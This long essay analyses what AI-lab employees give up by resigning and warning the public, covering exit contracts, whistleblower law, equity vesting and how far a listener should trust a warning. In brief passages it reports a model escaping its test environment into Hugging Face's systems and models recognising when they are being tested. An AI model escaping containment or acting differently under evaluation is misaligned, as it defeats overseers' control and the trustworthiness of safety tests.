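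Kokotajlo said on the podcast that one very powerful argument for signing was that he could keep his equity and criticise OpenAI anyway, assuming it would never dare to sue. He imagines that many of his former colleagues did roughly that. He also knows of friends who signed on their last day without reading the whole document, which warned them about their equity at the top and mentioned the promise not to criticise a couple of pages later. So not everyone who signed had weighed the money against their conscience and chosen the money.

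One reason he gave for refusing was that he expected superintelligence to transform the world by about the end of the decade, and he wondered whether he would rather have the extra money or something else when it was all over. Someone with that forecast values a retirement fund less than someone who expects to draw on it for thirty years. This is close to the condition in Spence's model of education, where studying is easier for more productive workers. Giving up equity may be a smaller sacrifice for people who are alarmed about AI than for people who aren't, and if so it is a better signal of alarm than it would be if everyone valued the equity equally.

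But the same forecast can also make giving up equity a greater sacrifice. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI makes her savings, including her shares, worthless and a 50 percent chance that it goes well and multiplies the value of her shares by ten. On average she should expect them to be worth five times today's price, so giving them up costs her more than it costs a colleague who thinks AI is overhyped. Kokotajlo didn't describe his reasoning in that much detail, but he did say that he had plenty of money after two years at OpenAI and that, for his family's well-being, the equity "basically didn't make a difference". He said this a year after learning that he could keep the equity, which might have coloured his memory, but in 2024, when he believed he had lost it, he also told the forum that his family was doing fine.

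Kokotajlo would probably have stayed at OpenAI if he had not lost confidence in its leadership. He gave that as his reason for resigning, and he has never mentioned a retirement plan or a better offer. His salary and unvested equity are therefore also part of what he gave up, although neither figure is public.

Kokotajlo gained a lot in the end. In September 2024 TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI. He founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours. In August 2026 he was back on a Lawfare podcast, discussing a proposal for the United States and China to be much more open about their AI research. This record alone might suggest that refusing to sign was very good for his career.

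Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have expected the rewards that followed his resignation. He told the podcast that he had expected a little news story and some approval from people who work on AI safety, and in 2024 he admitted to being a bit scared of media attention. Rewards he didn't expect can't have tempted him, so they shouldn't count much against his sincerity. They count more against researchers who resign now, who know what happened to him.

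Some of his supporters wanted to make the rewards more predictable. simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should repay part of his loss, to encourage others not to sign. Another commenter thought that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety. Either idea would have given people more reason to refuse, so more of them would have been free to talk, but each refusal would have been weaker evidence about the person refusing. That may well be a good trade if the public mainly needs information from insiders, but it is a bad one if the public already has the information and is trying to work out whom to believe.

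### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, by contrast, lost most of what he gave up by leaving Anthropic, not by speaking out. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so the company had no vested equity of his to threaten, and he would have lost the same shares if he had left silently. That loss is good evidence for his warning only if he wouldn't have left anyway.

The timing suggests that he wouldn't have, at least not then. His grant is not public, but at OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, the first six months of shares would be worth $750,000, and he needed to work about nine more weeks to get them. That is more than $80,000 a week on top of his salary. People who are bored or want to live nearer their parents usually wait nine weeks for that much money.

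Burnout or a furious row with a manager, as well as alarm, could make someone refuse to wait, and a new hire who finds the job disappointing might well quit within months. But a disappointed researcher would normally go to another AI company, where the pay is similar, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry. He told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of models getting harder to monitor and the pressure to win, and no other explanation has emerged.

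Leaving the industry is arguably the largest part of his sacrifice, although the headlines were about the shares. A rival could have given him a new grant to replace the lost one. He is unlikely to earn nearly as much outside AI, and he forgoes the difference every year he stays away. Because he is 27, the total could eventually be far larger than the value of the shares, but it could be small if he returns next year.

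Axios contrasted him with other researchers, particularly from Google, who had resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. That is a fair description of Hinton, but vested stock is generally a poor measure of what someone gave up by leaving. An employee who leaves after ten years keeps the shares she has earned but gives up those she would have earned the next year. Her loss is the difference between what she has after leaving and what she would have had by staying, and a veteran can easily lose more than a newcomer.

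Coxon also kept his OpenAI equity, which may be worth more than everything he gave up at Anthropic, since he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He may not be able to spend it yet. The researcher with the nameless new company, for instance, had about $700,000 of vested OpenAI equity that he could not access. Still, Coxon was not risking most of his family's wealth, as Kokotajlo believed he himself was.

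The OpenAI stake makes his sacrifice smaller, but it also makes his warning a little more believable, because he stands to lose money if people listen to him. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of recklessness, so he probably wasn't attacking Anthropic to help OpenAI.

Coxon's loss at Anthropic is evidence against a different suspicion, that AI researchers make frightening statements to advertise how powerful their products are. In his post he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and since he owned no Anthropic shares, advertising for the company would have earned him nothing. He could still have wanted to be famous.

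Coxon did become famous. His post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published its story. Axios presented the loss of his equity as new information, so most of the attention seems to have come from the warning itself and the fact that he had worked at both companies. The sacrifice made people take him more seriously afterwards, but it didn't make the post spread. Nobody could have counted on an audience that large, but a researcher in his position could reasonably have expected some attention and perhaps offers of work from non-profits, since Kokotajlo had received both.

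It is hardest to estimate how much he lost by speaking out rather than just leaving. If he had left quietly, he could have returned to either company or joined a third whenever he liked. That would be harder now that he has publicly accused two of the industry's best-paying employers of gambling with people's lives. The loss means little to him if he never intends to go back, but it would matter a good deal to someone who was only pretending to be alarmed and wanted to keep their options open, which makes it a useful signal of sincerity.

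### What people gain without resigning

Not everything a leaver gains afterwards is a reward for the warning, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's career shows. OpenAI fired him in 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Because he didn't choose to leave, what he lost by leaving is no evidence of what he believed.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, but he did have a choice about speaking. Kokotajlo said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Aschenbrenner had been at the company for less than a year and had no vested equity, but that OpenAI offered to let some vest if he signed its agreement. Aschenbrenner refused. Kokotajlo believed that he "just actually lost it", because OpenAI had offered him something extra and so was under less pressure to back down than when it threatened to cancel pay that people had already earned. Neither Kokotajlo nor Dwarkesh Patel, the host, was certain of this.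 If they were right, Aschenbrenner lost equity by keeping his freedom to speak, while Kokotajlo in the end did not.

Aschenbrenner then published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays predicting AGI within a few years, and founded an investment fund of the same name. He attracted readers and investors without resigning in protest. Like Kokotajlo, he had inside experience, a striking forecast and the ability to write. Kokotajlo would presumably have had some of his success even if he had signed the agreement and never criticised OpenAI. Only the rest is a gain from speaking out, and nobody can say how large it is.

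Making money from a forecast also doesn't show that the forecaster is insincere. Someone who expects AGI within a few years has good reason to invest in it, and so does someone who only wants other people to expect it. A gain should worry an audience only if it was big and predictable enough to make the warning worthwhile for a person who didn't believe it. Hinton had little to gain, and Kokotajlo did not foresee what he gained. Coxon is the most open to doubt, but only because he was the last of the three and had seen what happened to the others, and he also gave up the most by leaving when he did.

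| | Would they have left anyway? | Price of leaving | Price of speaking | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton (Google, May 2023) | Yes, by his own account | Little or nothing; he retired from a part-time job at the age he had planned | None apparent | Freedom to speak and a larger audience; he was already famous |
| Kokotajlo (OpenAI, April 2024) | Probably not | Salary and unvested equity; amounts not public | About $2 million in vested equity, which he expected to lose but kept | A place on TIME's list, his own non-profit and a large readership, mostly unforeseen |
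| Coxon (Anthropic, September 2026) | Probably not, at least not before his shares vested | All his Anthropic shares, and the industry's pay for as long as he stays out | Job prospects at AI companies; possibly some of the value of his OpenAI equity | More than 115 million views; anything lasting is still unclear |

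## Exit contracts, whistleblower law and the price of speaking

Under the terms of OpenAI's exit papers, Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose about $2 million for keeping his freedom to criticise the company. A blank set from 2024 has since become public. It contains a short letter confirming the employee's resignation and a contract, titled General Release, for the employee to sign.

### OpenAI's exit papers

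In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told the employee that her units, the company's form of equity, would stop vesting on her last day, as equity would at any employer. But it also told her that she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep the units that had already vested. This rule came from the agreements under which staff received their units, and anyone who noticed it there would probably have expected to sign a promise not to sue.

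The General Release included a promise not to sue, but it went much further. In return for signing, she got only permission to keep the vested units she had already earned.

Paragraph 14 mattered most for someone who wanted to warn the public. In it, she agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. Paragraph 10 required her to keep the agreement itself secret. She could discuss its terms only with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if a family member disclosed them.

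Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established that she had broken these promises, it could take back her equity and claim damages and legal costs. So in principle, even someone who signed in 2024 could post an angry thread in 2029 and lose equity she had earned in 2021. A private arbitrator in San Francisco would hear the case, with no judge or jury.

She also had less time than the letter implied, because the release lapsed unless she signed it within seven days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that a week left little time to find an outside lawyer. Paragraph 9 nevertheless required the employee to declare that she was signing without duress.

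She could still give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, although she gave up any money she might have received as a result. She also dropped all legal claims over past retaliation and whistleblowing. An employee who had signed could therefore tell a regulator that a model was dangerous, but the public would only have seen the employee leave without comment.

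Shen (2024) wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in separation agreements for years. Normally the employer offers severance money in exchange for a signature, and an employee who refuses loses only that money. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer had told Vox this was "egregious and unusual".

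### Vox's reports and OpenAI's retreat

Piper described the agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. People were wondering why no former OpenAI employee would explain what was going on, and she gave the reason in a passage that Willison (2024) reposted the same day.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and called this "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai". Piper's second report, on 22 May, made his ignorance harder to believe. Vox had obtained company documents, signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad power over staff equity. His signature shows that he had the chance to know about the provision, though chief executives sometimes sign documents without reading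 them.

The same report described a former employee who turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and told him that it could prevent him from selling it. For units in a private company, this is nearly as bad as cancellation, because staff could sell them only at events that OpenAI organised. In his post, Altman promised not to cancel anyone's units but did not say who would be allowed to sell.

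On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing most of them from the non-disparagement clause. The company made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

Some former employees remained unconvinced by Altman's explanation. In April 2025 a group of twelve filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so he was not a neutral witness, but lying in a signed court declaration is riskier than lying in a post on X.

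In July 2024 McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on LessWrong that his company, too, had put non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never linked non-disparagement to vested equity and had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He promised that it would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He regretted that some past agreements had been unclear on this point. A critic replied that the agreements they had seen were clear and forbade employees to mention the clause at all.

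Refusing to sign cost far less at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because departing Anthropic employees risked only their severance pay. With both companies, though, outsiders could not tell who had promised to keep quiet.

### What silence and praise are worth

Suppose 100 people leave an AI company in a year, and 50 of them have a serious complaint about its safety practices. If everyone is free to talk, perhaps 30 of those 50 will complain in public. That leaves 70 silent people, 20 of whom have a complaint. An outsider who knows nothing else about a silent former employee should put the chance that she has a complaint at 29 percent. This is well below the 50 percent for the whole group, so her silence is mildly reassuring.

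Now suppose the company makes all 100 sign a strict non-disparagement clause, and only two people dare to complain. Of the 98 who say nothing, 48, or 49 percent, have a complaint. The outsider can now infer almost nothing from her silence. If the company also keeps the clause secret, he will still believe the figure is 29 percent. Anyone who took the quiet around OpenAI before May 2024 as a sign of contentment was making this mistake.

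*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from about the end of May 2024, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI, of whom only five had said publicly that the company had released them. The post asked former staff who were free to criticize OpenAI to say so publicly, so that the silence of the rest would be more conspicuous. The idea came from warrant canaries, which are statements by companies that they have never received a secret government order for their customers' data. Companies that publish one take it down if such an order arrives.

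Few people responded, even though many had been released. Piper said in the discussion that she was quite confident OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely. About half a dozen former employees she had known before the release had all told her they had been released, and many others had since confirmed it. One person in the thread had not announced their release because OpenAI's email freed them from the non-disparagement clause but, as far as they could tell, not from the secrecy clause. They felt unable to say that the non-disparagement clause had ever applied to them, and wrote to the company's HR department for permission. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had also signed, thought most people did not want their names attached to a controversy. Because former employees could have had either reason for staying quiet, their silence about the agreement was as hard to interpret as silence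 about the company.

Piper said that the only agreements OpenAI had not withdrawn were the mutual ones, including Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI to start their company. As long as Sutskever's agreement stands, his lack of public criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety is very weak evidence that he approved of it.

Praise from a former employee loses value too, because a non-disparagement clause stops only criticism. Suppose a researcher who has signed one thinks that OpenAI tests its models well but that its leaders are reckless. She can publish only the first opinion, so readers will mistake her mixed verdict for an endorsement. The LessWrong post expressed particular concern about signatories who now worked in AI policy or tested AI models for dangers, some of them in government. One commenter argued that even if such a person could truthfully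 swear that the agreement had never influenced their work, third parties would be unwise to believe it.

Hilton thought this exaggerated the problem. He said that criticising companies is rarely part of those jobs, and that some people may not have noticed the clause when they signed. A METR researcher's account partly supports him. The researcher had signed, had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before the scandal, and was pretty sure it had never occurred to them that the company could claw it back. Hilton is probably right about many of the people who signed. But an outsider cannot tell which of them have forgotten the clause and which think about it before every interview, and so has to discount praise from both groups.

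### Opinions without facts

After OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, former employees still had a duty of confidentiality. Most had signed a separate confidentiality agreement on joining, and paragraph 12 of the General Release repeated the duty in very broad terms, covering not only trade secrets and data but also strategies, forecasts, policies, staffing and even "philosophies". A former employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to reveal any of it.

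The METR researcher put confidentiality first among the things that discourage criticism of AI companies. Confidentiality already rules out any complaint based on what a person saw at work, so the non-disparagement clause affects only complaints based on public information. The researcher also mentioned informal pressure. Even without a contract, a company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

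This limits the kind of warning the public gets. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI. He was free to publish that because it is a judgement, but he was not free to publish any memo or test result that had led him to it. Platformer headlined an article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Coxon's remark that models were getting harder to monitor is closer to a factual claim, but any measurements behind it would be Anthropic's property.

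If a leaver could publish the test results that frightened her, other researchers could check them, and her sincerity and the money she gave up would hardly matter. Because she can't, her audience has to judge her instead of her evidence, and her sacrifice is one of the few things they can see about her. Much of the interest in what leavers gave up comes from this, and such sacrifices matter most as signals when the facts are confidential.

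### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower law could bring out some of those facts by making it safer to report them, but until recently it did little for AI researchers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated (quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*). A researcher who thinks her employer's next model might escape its control usually can't point to a law the company is breaking, as an engineer could if her employer were dumping chemicals in a river.

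California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier AI companies to punish certain employees for reporting dangers or to bar them by contract from doing so. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object that it protects safety reports only when the risk is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The final law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects what they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on it. Joe Benton, a safety researcher,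 might have qualified if he had written to the attorney general. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. SB 53 would not have protected either of them for a post on X.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of 20 August 2026, Congress had enacted neither. If neither passes before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals in the next Congress.

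The bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues cite a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told a government body. The bill would also make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers and keep their retaliation claims out of forced arbitration. Paragraph 20 of OpenAI's General Release imposed forced arbitration.

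Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it would come into play too late. It helps someone who has already spoken and is defending herself, while most people decide whether to speak without knowing what a court would say. They cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. The METR researcher's experience fits this. Legal advice eventually suggested that the whole OpenAI agreement was unlikely to hold up, years too late to be useful. For financial companies there is already a stricter rule, under which merely imposing such an agreement is an offence, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. They also want Congress to add a sentence that makes taking back equity an explicit form of illegal retaliation, because a court might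 otherwise dismiss the value of shares in a private company as speculative. (Koch runs a non-profit that advises AI whistleblowers, so he would be expected to want more protection, but the point about equity is hard to argue with after 2024.)

Federal legislation could also take protection away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Unless the final text made an exception, it might override SB 53's whistleblower rules too.

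These laws would change what the public hears less than one might expect, since they mainly protect reports to officials. A regulator who receives a report can ask the company for documents instead of guessing whether the whistleblower is sincere. A frightened researcher can therefore do much more good by reporting to a regulator than by writing a viral post, provided that the regulator has the staff to follow up. The laws could also make viral posts a little more suspect, because people may reasonably ask why someone skipped a safe official route.

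### Shares that vest sooner and sell more easily

While legislators debated whistleblower protections, AI companies were reducing the equity that new employees would lose by leaving early, mostly to attract staff. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from the industry-standard 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the change should encourage new employees to take risks. xAI had made a similar change that summer.

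Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares. Under the 12-month vesting cliff, he would have left with none, so he would have had a strong reason to wait until November.

Coxon left Anthropic without waiting for shares that might have been worth $750,000. With monthly vesting and no cliff, he would have kept about $500,000 of that and given up only about $250,000 by not staying nine more weeks. That is still a lot to refuse, but many people who are merely fed up might refuse it too. A cliff creates a date before which almost nobody leaves without a strong reason, so anyone who does leave stands out. As companies drop their cliffs, that evidence disappears, and employees become no freer to speak.

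The size of equity awards has the opposite effect. An OpenAI employee who resigns over her fears gives up about six times as much equity a year as a Google employee would have when Google went public, according to the inflation-adjusted averages that Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Awards can also grow so large that alarmed employees stay and the public hears no warning, as in the invented case where the sacrifice was $4 million and nobody resigned.

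When people can sell their shares also matters. Staff at private companies usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy employees' shares. Sayidali and colleagues think that control over these sales gives AI companies enormous leverage, and OpenAI's threat to keep a former employee from selling illustrates this. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that OpenAI had also not let staff donate shares since 2022, and that earlier fears about losing equity over non-disparagement terms had added to employees' frustration. Even so, Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion.

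A stock market listing ends this kind of control. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press. Companies that go public usually bar staff from selling shares for about six months, a period called a lock-up. A lock-up of that length would keep Anthropic's employees from selling until May 2027.

An employee who leaves with vested shares cannot sell them during a lock-up, so a warning that frightens investors costs her money. Ho held shares in OpenAI, which had not yet listed, and he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not sell until after a listing and a lock-up. Yet he had just said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that the price could fall by half. The shares were a huge proportion of his net worth, and his new company planned to sell data to the same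 AI companies. His warning was about money rather than catastrophe, but it was more believable because it went against his own interest.

Once the lock-up ends, an employee can sell all her shares before warning the public. She then loses no money on her shares by speaking, so her warning is weaker evidence that she means it. She would also have no stake in the company's success, which would reassure listeners who worry about conflicts of interest. The end of the lock-up affects long-serving employees most, since newcomers have few vested shares to sell.

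### Repaying people who leave

If funders turned simeon_c's idea of repaying part of Kokotajlo's loss into a standing offer, everyone who came after him would lose less money by speaking out. The model of resignation shows roughly how large such an offer could be before it did harm.

The researcher in the earlier example would lose $2 million by leaving and gain $0.5 million in public rewards, a net loss of $1.5 million. If she is alarmed and would give up more than that to stop helping build something dangerous, she leaves. A colleague who is alarmed but would give up only $1 million stays. If a foundation then promises $1 million to anyone who resigns with a warning, the net loss falls to $0.5 million. That is less than the colleague would give up, so she leaves too. A researcher who isn't alarmed would still lose $0.5 million by pretending, so he stays. The foundation's promise therefore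 produces another sincere warning and no false ones.

If the foundation promises $1.8 million, the net loss shrinks to $0.2 million, which is less than the public rewards, so the unalarmed researcher can profit by faking alarm. The most the foundation can safely promise in this example is just under $1.5 million. In practice it would have to guess the safe amount, because nobody knows what the public rewards are worth to a particular person. That amount also shrinks as more leavers become famous.

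A better fund might pay people for refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause, whatever they say afterwards. Someone who praised her old employer would get as much as someone who denounced it, so the fund would not reward people for raising the alarm. This would have suited Kokotajlo, who did not yet know what he wanted to say when he refused. But OpenAI no longer makes people choose between their vested equity and their freedom to speak, so the fund would have less to repay, mainly lost salary, unvested equity and legal fees. Replacing a year's equity for 20 leavers, at OpenAI's average, would cost $30 million, which would buy a lot of other safety work. Paying for lawyers would be far cheaper, and the money would go to people whose companies were trying to silence them.

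### More voices, weaker signals

The table returns to the invented company with 400 alarmed and 400 unalarmed research staff. The top row repeats the earlier figures for resignations. The other rows are guesses about how the same staff might behave if warning the public cost them less and, in the lowest-cost case, did not require them to resign.

| Price of warning | Alarmed who warn | Unalarmed who warn | Chance that someone who warns is alarmed | Chance that someone silent is alarmed |
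|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 1 | 95% | 49% |
| Moderate | 60 | 8 | 88% | 46% |
| Very low | 240 | 120 | 67% | 36% |

Lowering the cost of speaking from high to moderate seems worthwhile, because the public hears from three times as many alarmed people and each warning is only slightly less trustworthy. When the cost is very low, a single warning is weak evidence about the person who gives it, but silence starts to be informative, as it was for the staff who declined to sign the statement that cost nothing to sign.

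The cost of speaking also affects who speaks. When it is high, those who speak are likely to have savings, no dependants or an unusually strong conviction that catastrophe is near. When it is moderate, a mildly worried engineer with two children and a mortgage can also afford to speak, and her view may be closer to what most of her colleagues think.

How good the bargain is depends on what people are free to say once they can speak without losing much. If confidentiality clauses still cover everything that matters, the 60 people in the middle row can offer only their opinions, and the last 40 may add little to what the public learned from the first 20. If some of them can take documents to a regulator, one report may be worth more than all the opinions together, and it would not need a sacrifice to be credible.

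## Why a sincere warning can still be wrong

When a researcher gives up a fortune to warn the public about AI, many people draw a conclusion about AI as well as about the researcher. Spelled out, their reasoning goes something like this:

1. The leaver paid a high price to give the warning.
2. People pay a high price only for what they believe.
3. Insiders who believe that AI could be catastrophic have good grounds for believing it.
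4. So the danger is probably real.

What the leaver gave up is evidence for the first two claims, though neither always holds. Geoffrey Hinton gave up almost nothing to leave Google, and a worn-out researcher may give up $2 million for reasons unrelated to AI. Both claims probably hold in Jacob Coxon's case. Even Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks the episode was very bad for the field, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that Coxon had acted "genuinely and with good intentions".

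Losing money by resigning doesn't improve anyone's judgement, so a sincere warning still needs separate evidence that it is well founded. Many Enron employees still had much of their retirement savings in the energy company's shares when it collapsed in 2001, so they presumably believed in the company. They were wrong because the few people who knew about its hidden debts had not told them.

### How far sincerity can move a listener

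Take a listener who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is gravely dangerous. She has a friend who does research at a frontier AI company, and she assumes that people in his position respond to what they see at work, but imperfectly. If the danger is grave, 60 percent of them become alarmed. If it isn't, 30 percent become alarmed anyway. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones.)

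The friend signs the mild public statement from the earlier example, which 90 percent of alarmed researchers and 60 percent of the others sign. If the danger is grave, 78 of every 100 researchers sign: 54 of the 60 who are alarmed and 24 of the 40 who aren't. If it isn't grave, 69 sign. His signature is only about 1.13 times as probable if the danger is grave as if it isn't, so it raises her estimate from 20 percent to about 22 percent.

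She learns more if he resigns with a public warning. In the earlier example, 5 percent of alarmed researchers and 0.25 percent of the others did this. At those rates, 310 researchers in every 10,000 resign with a warning if the danger is grave, and about 168 if it isn't. That ratio of about 1.85 raises her estimate to about 32 percent.

Now suppose she could read his mind and became certain that he was alarmed. Alarm is twice as common if the danger is grave, so her estimate would rise to 33 percent and no higher, whether he had given up $2 million or $200 million. His resignation had already raised her estimate almost that far, and she still thinks the danger is probably not grave.

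The limit depends on how well insiders judge. The table shows where the listener ends up under different assumptions about insiders, starting from 20 percent each time.

| Insiders who become alarmed | After a signature | After a costly resignation | If she is certain he is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% whether or not the danger is grave | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% if it is grave, 30% if not | 22% | 32% | 33% |
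| 60% if it is grave, 6% if not | 24% | 59% | 71% |

If insiders become alarmed just as often when there is nothing to fear as when there is, perhaps because the companies hire people who already worry, then she learns nothing about AI from any resignation. If they rarely raise a false alarm, the same resignation raises her estimate from 20 percent to 59 percent. So two people can agree that Coxon is sincere and still disagree widely about how much weight to give his warning.

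Her starting estimate also matters. With the 60 and 30 percent figures, someone who started at 1 percent would end at only about 2 percent, even if she were certain that her friend was alarmed.

Several insiders could raise her estimate further if they had formed their views independently. If she picked three at random and found all three alarmed, her estimate would reach 67 percent. But colleagues talk to each other and read the same essays. If one persuasive teammate had convinced all three, she would learn little more from them than from one, and her estimate should stay close to 33 percent.

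### What insiders can see

An employee who resigns to warn about AI can disclose facts about the company, report what her colleagues believe, or forecast what AI will do. Her job gives her a much bigger advantage over outsiders in some of these than in others.

An insider's advantage is greatest with facts. An employee may know whether her team skipped a safety test before a launch, when almost nobody outside the company does. A document can also settle the question, so her audience doesn't have to rely on her character for long. Coxon made at least one claim like this when he told Axios that AI models "know when they're being tested", and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers elsewhere can look for the same behaviour in models that the companies have released, so his lost shares hardly matter in judging whether he was right.

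In his most famous sentence, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. That is a claim about their beliefs, and it could be true even if AI were harmless. The claim has held up well. Within two days Evan Hubinger had publicly agreed with it, and so, according to Lichtenberg, had two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. Lambert, who has no sympathy for the forecast, also thinks a substantial group at the companies holds such views, though he isn't sure it is a majority.

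Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026), but he still published a plan to keep building. The blogger concluded that the disagreement "was never about the facts", which seems about right. Two people can agree that AI may be catastrophic and still disagree about whether a worried company should keep building it, and what Coxon gave up has no bearing on which of them is right.

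Coxon's warning about Anthropic itself was a forecast, since he had not seen the company compromise safety. He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". Inside knowledge helps with part of this forecast, because Coxon had seen models before the public did and knew how much pressure his colleagues were under. But nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system, and working at Anthropic makes it no easier to predict what one would do to people than working at a university. Anyone can read Coxon's arguments on that question and judge them without knowing who made them.

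His forecast is also hard to score. He said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, so humanity's survival to 2031 would not prove him wrong. Even someone who put the chance at 10 percent would expect humanity to survive. A better test is whether Anthropic starts to skip steps in its oversight, because at least a regulator or an outside auditor could see that much sooner.

### The complaint that Coxon gave no specifics

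Many journalists were annoyed that Coxon offered a forecast rather than facts. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) collects some of their complaints. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed nothing secret about their practices. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted proof of specific acts of negligence, so that somebody could correct them, and expected public fear to lead to "terrible policy". Forlini herself asked for emails, screenshots and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs.

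As a description of Coxon's post, this is accurate, but there are two good replies to it.

Confidentiality clauses protect emails and screenshots, so Coxon could not have published them without risking a lawsuit. People who still work at the companies risk their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, while they said it was punishing them for being outspoken. An outsider can't easily judge between these accounts without seeing the information, which is presumably still secret. The researchers also argued that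 safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. Whoever is right, anyone still at OpenAI who was thinking of giving a journalist specifics has probably become more careful.

Confidentiality doesn't excuse all of Coxon's vagueness, though. Forlini also complained that he hadn't suggested any new legislation, and he could have suggested some without revealing anything confidential. She did acknowledge that his lack of detail might help other researchers speak up, since they would feel less pressure to prove their case.

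The other reply is that a forecast about an industry doesn't depend on anyone having misbehaved. A banker in 2006 could have warned that the mortgage market was heading for a crash without accusing her own bank of anything, because much of the danger came from what all the lenders were doing together. Miles Brundage made a similar argument about AI when he left OpenAI in 2024. In a passage that Fortune quoted, he wrote that companies are tempted to cut corners partly because their interests differ from society's, and that they find it hard to make credible commitments about safety or to verify each other's. If he is right, companies may cut corners even if everyone who works at them is conscientious.

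This reply weakens the case for listening to insiders in particular, because an economist who has never visited an AI company could make Brundage's argument about incentives just as well.

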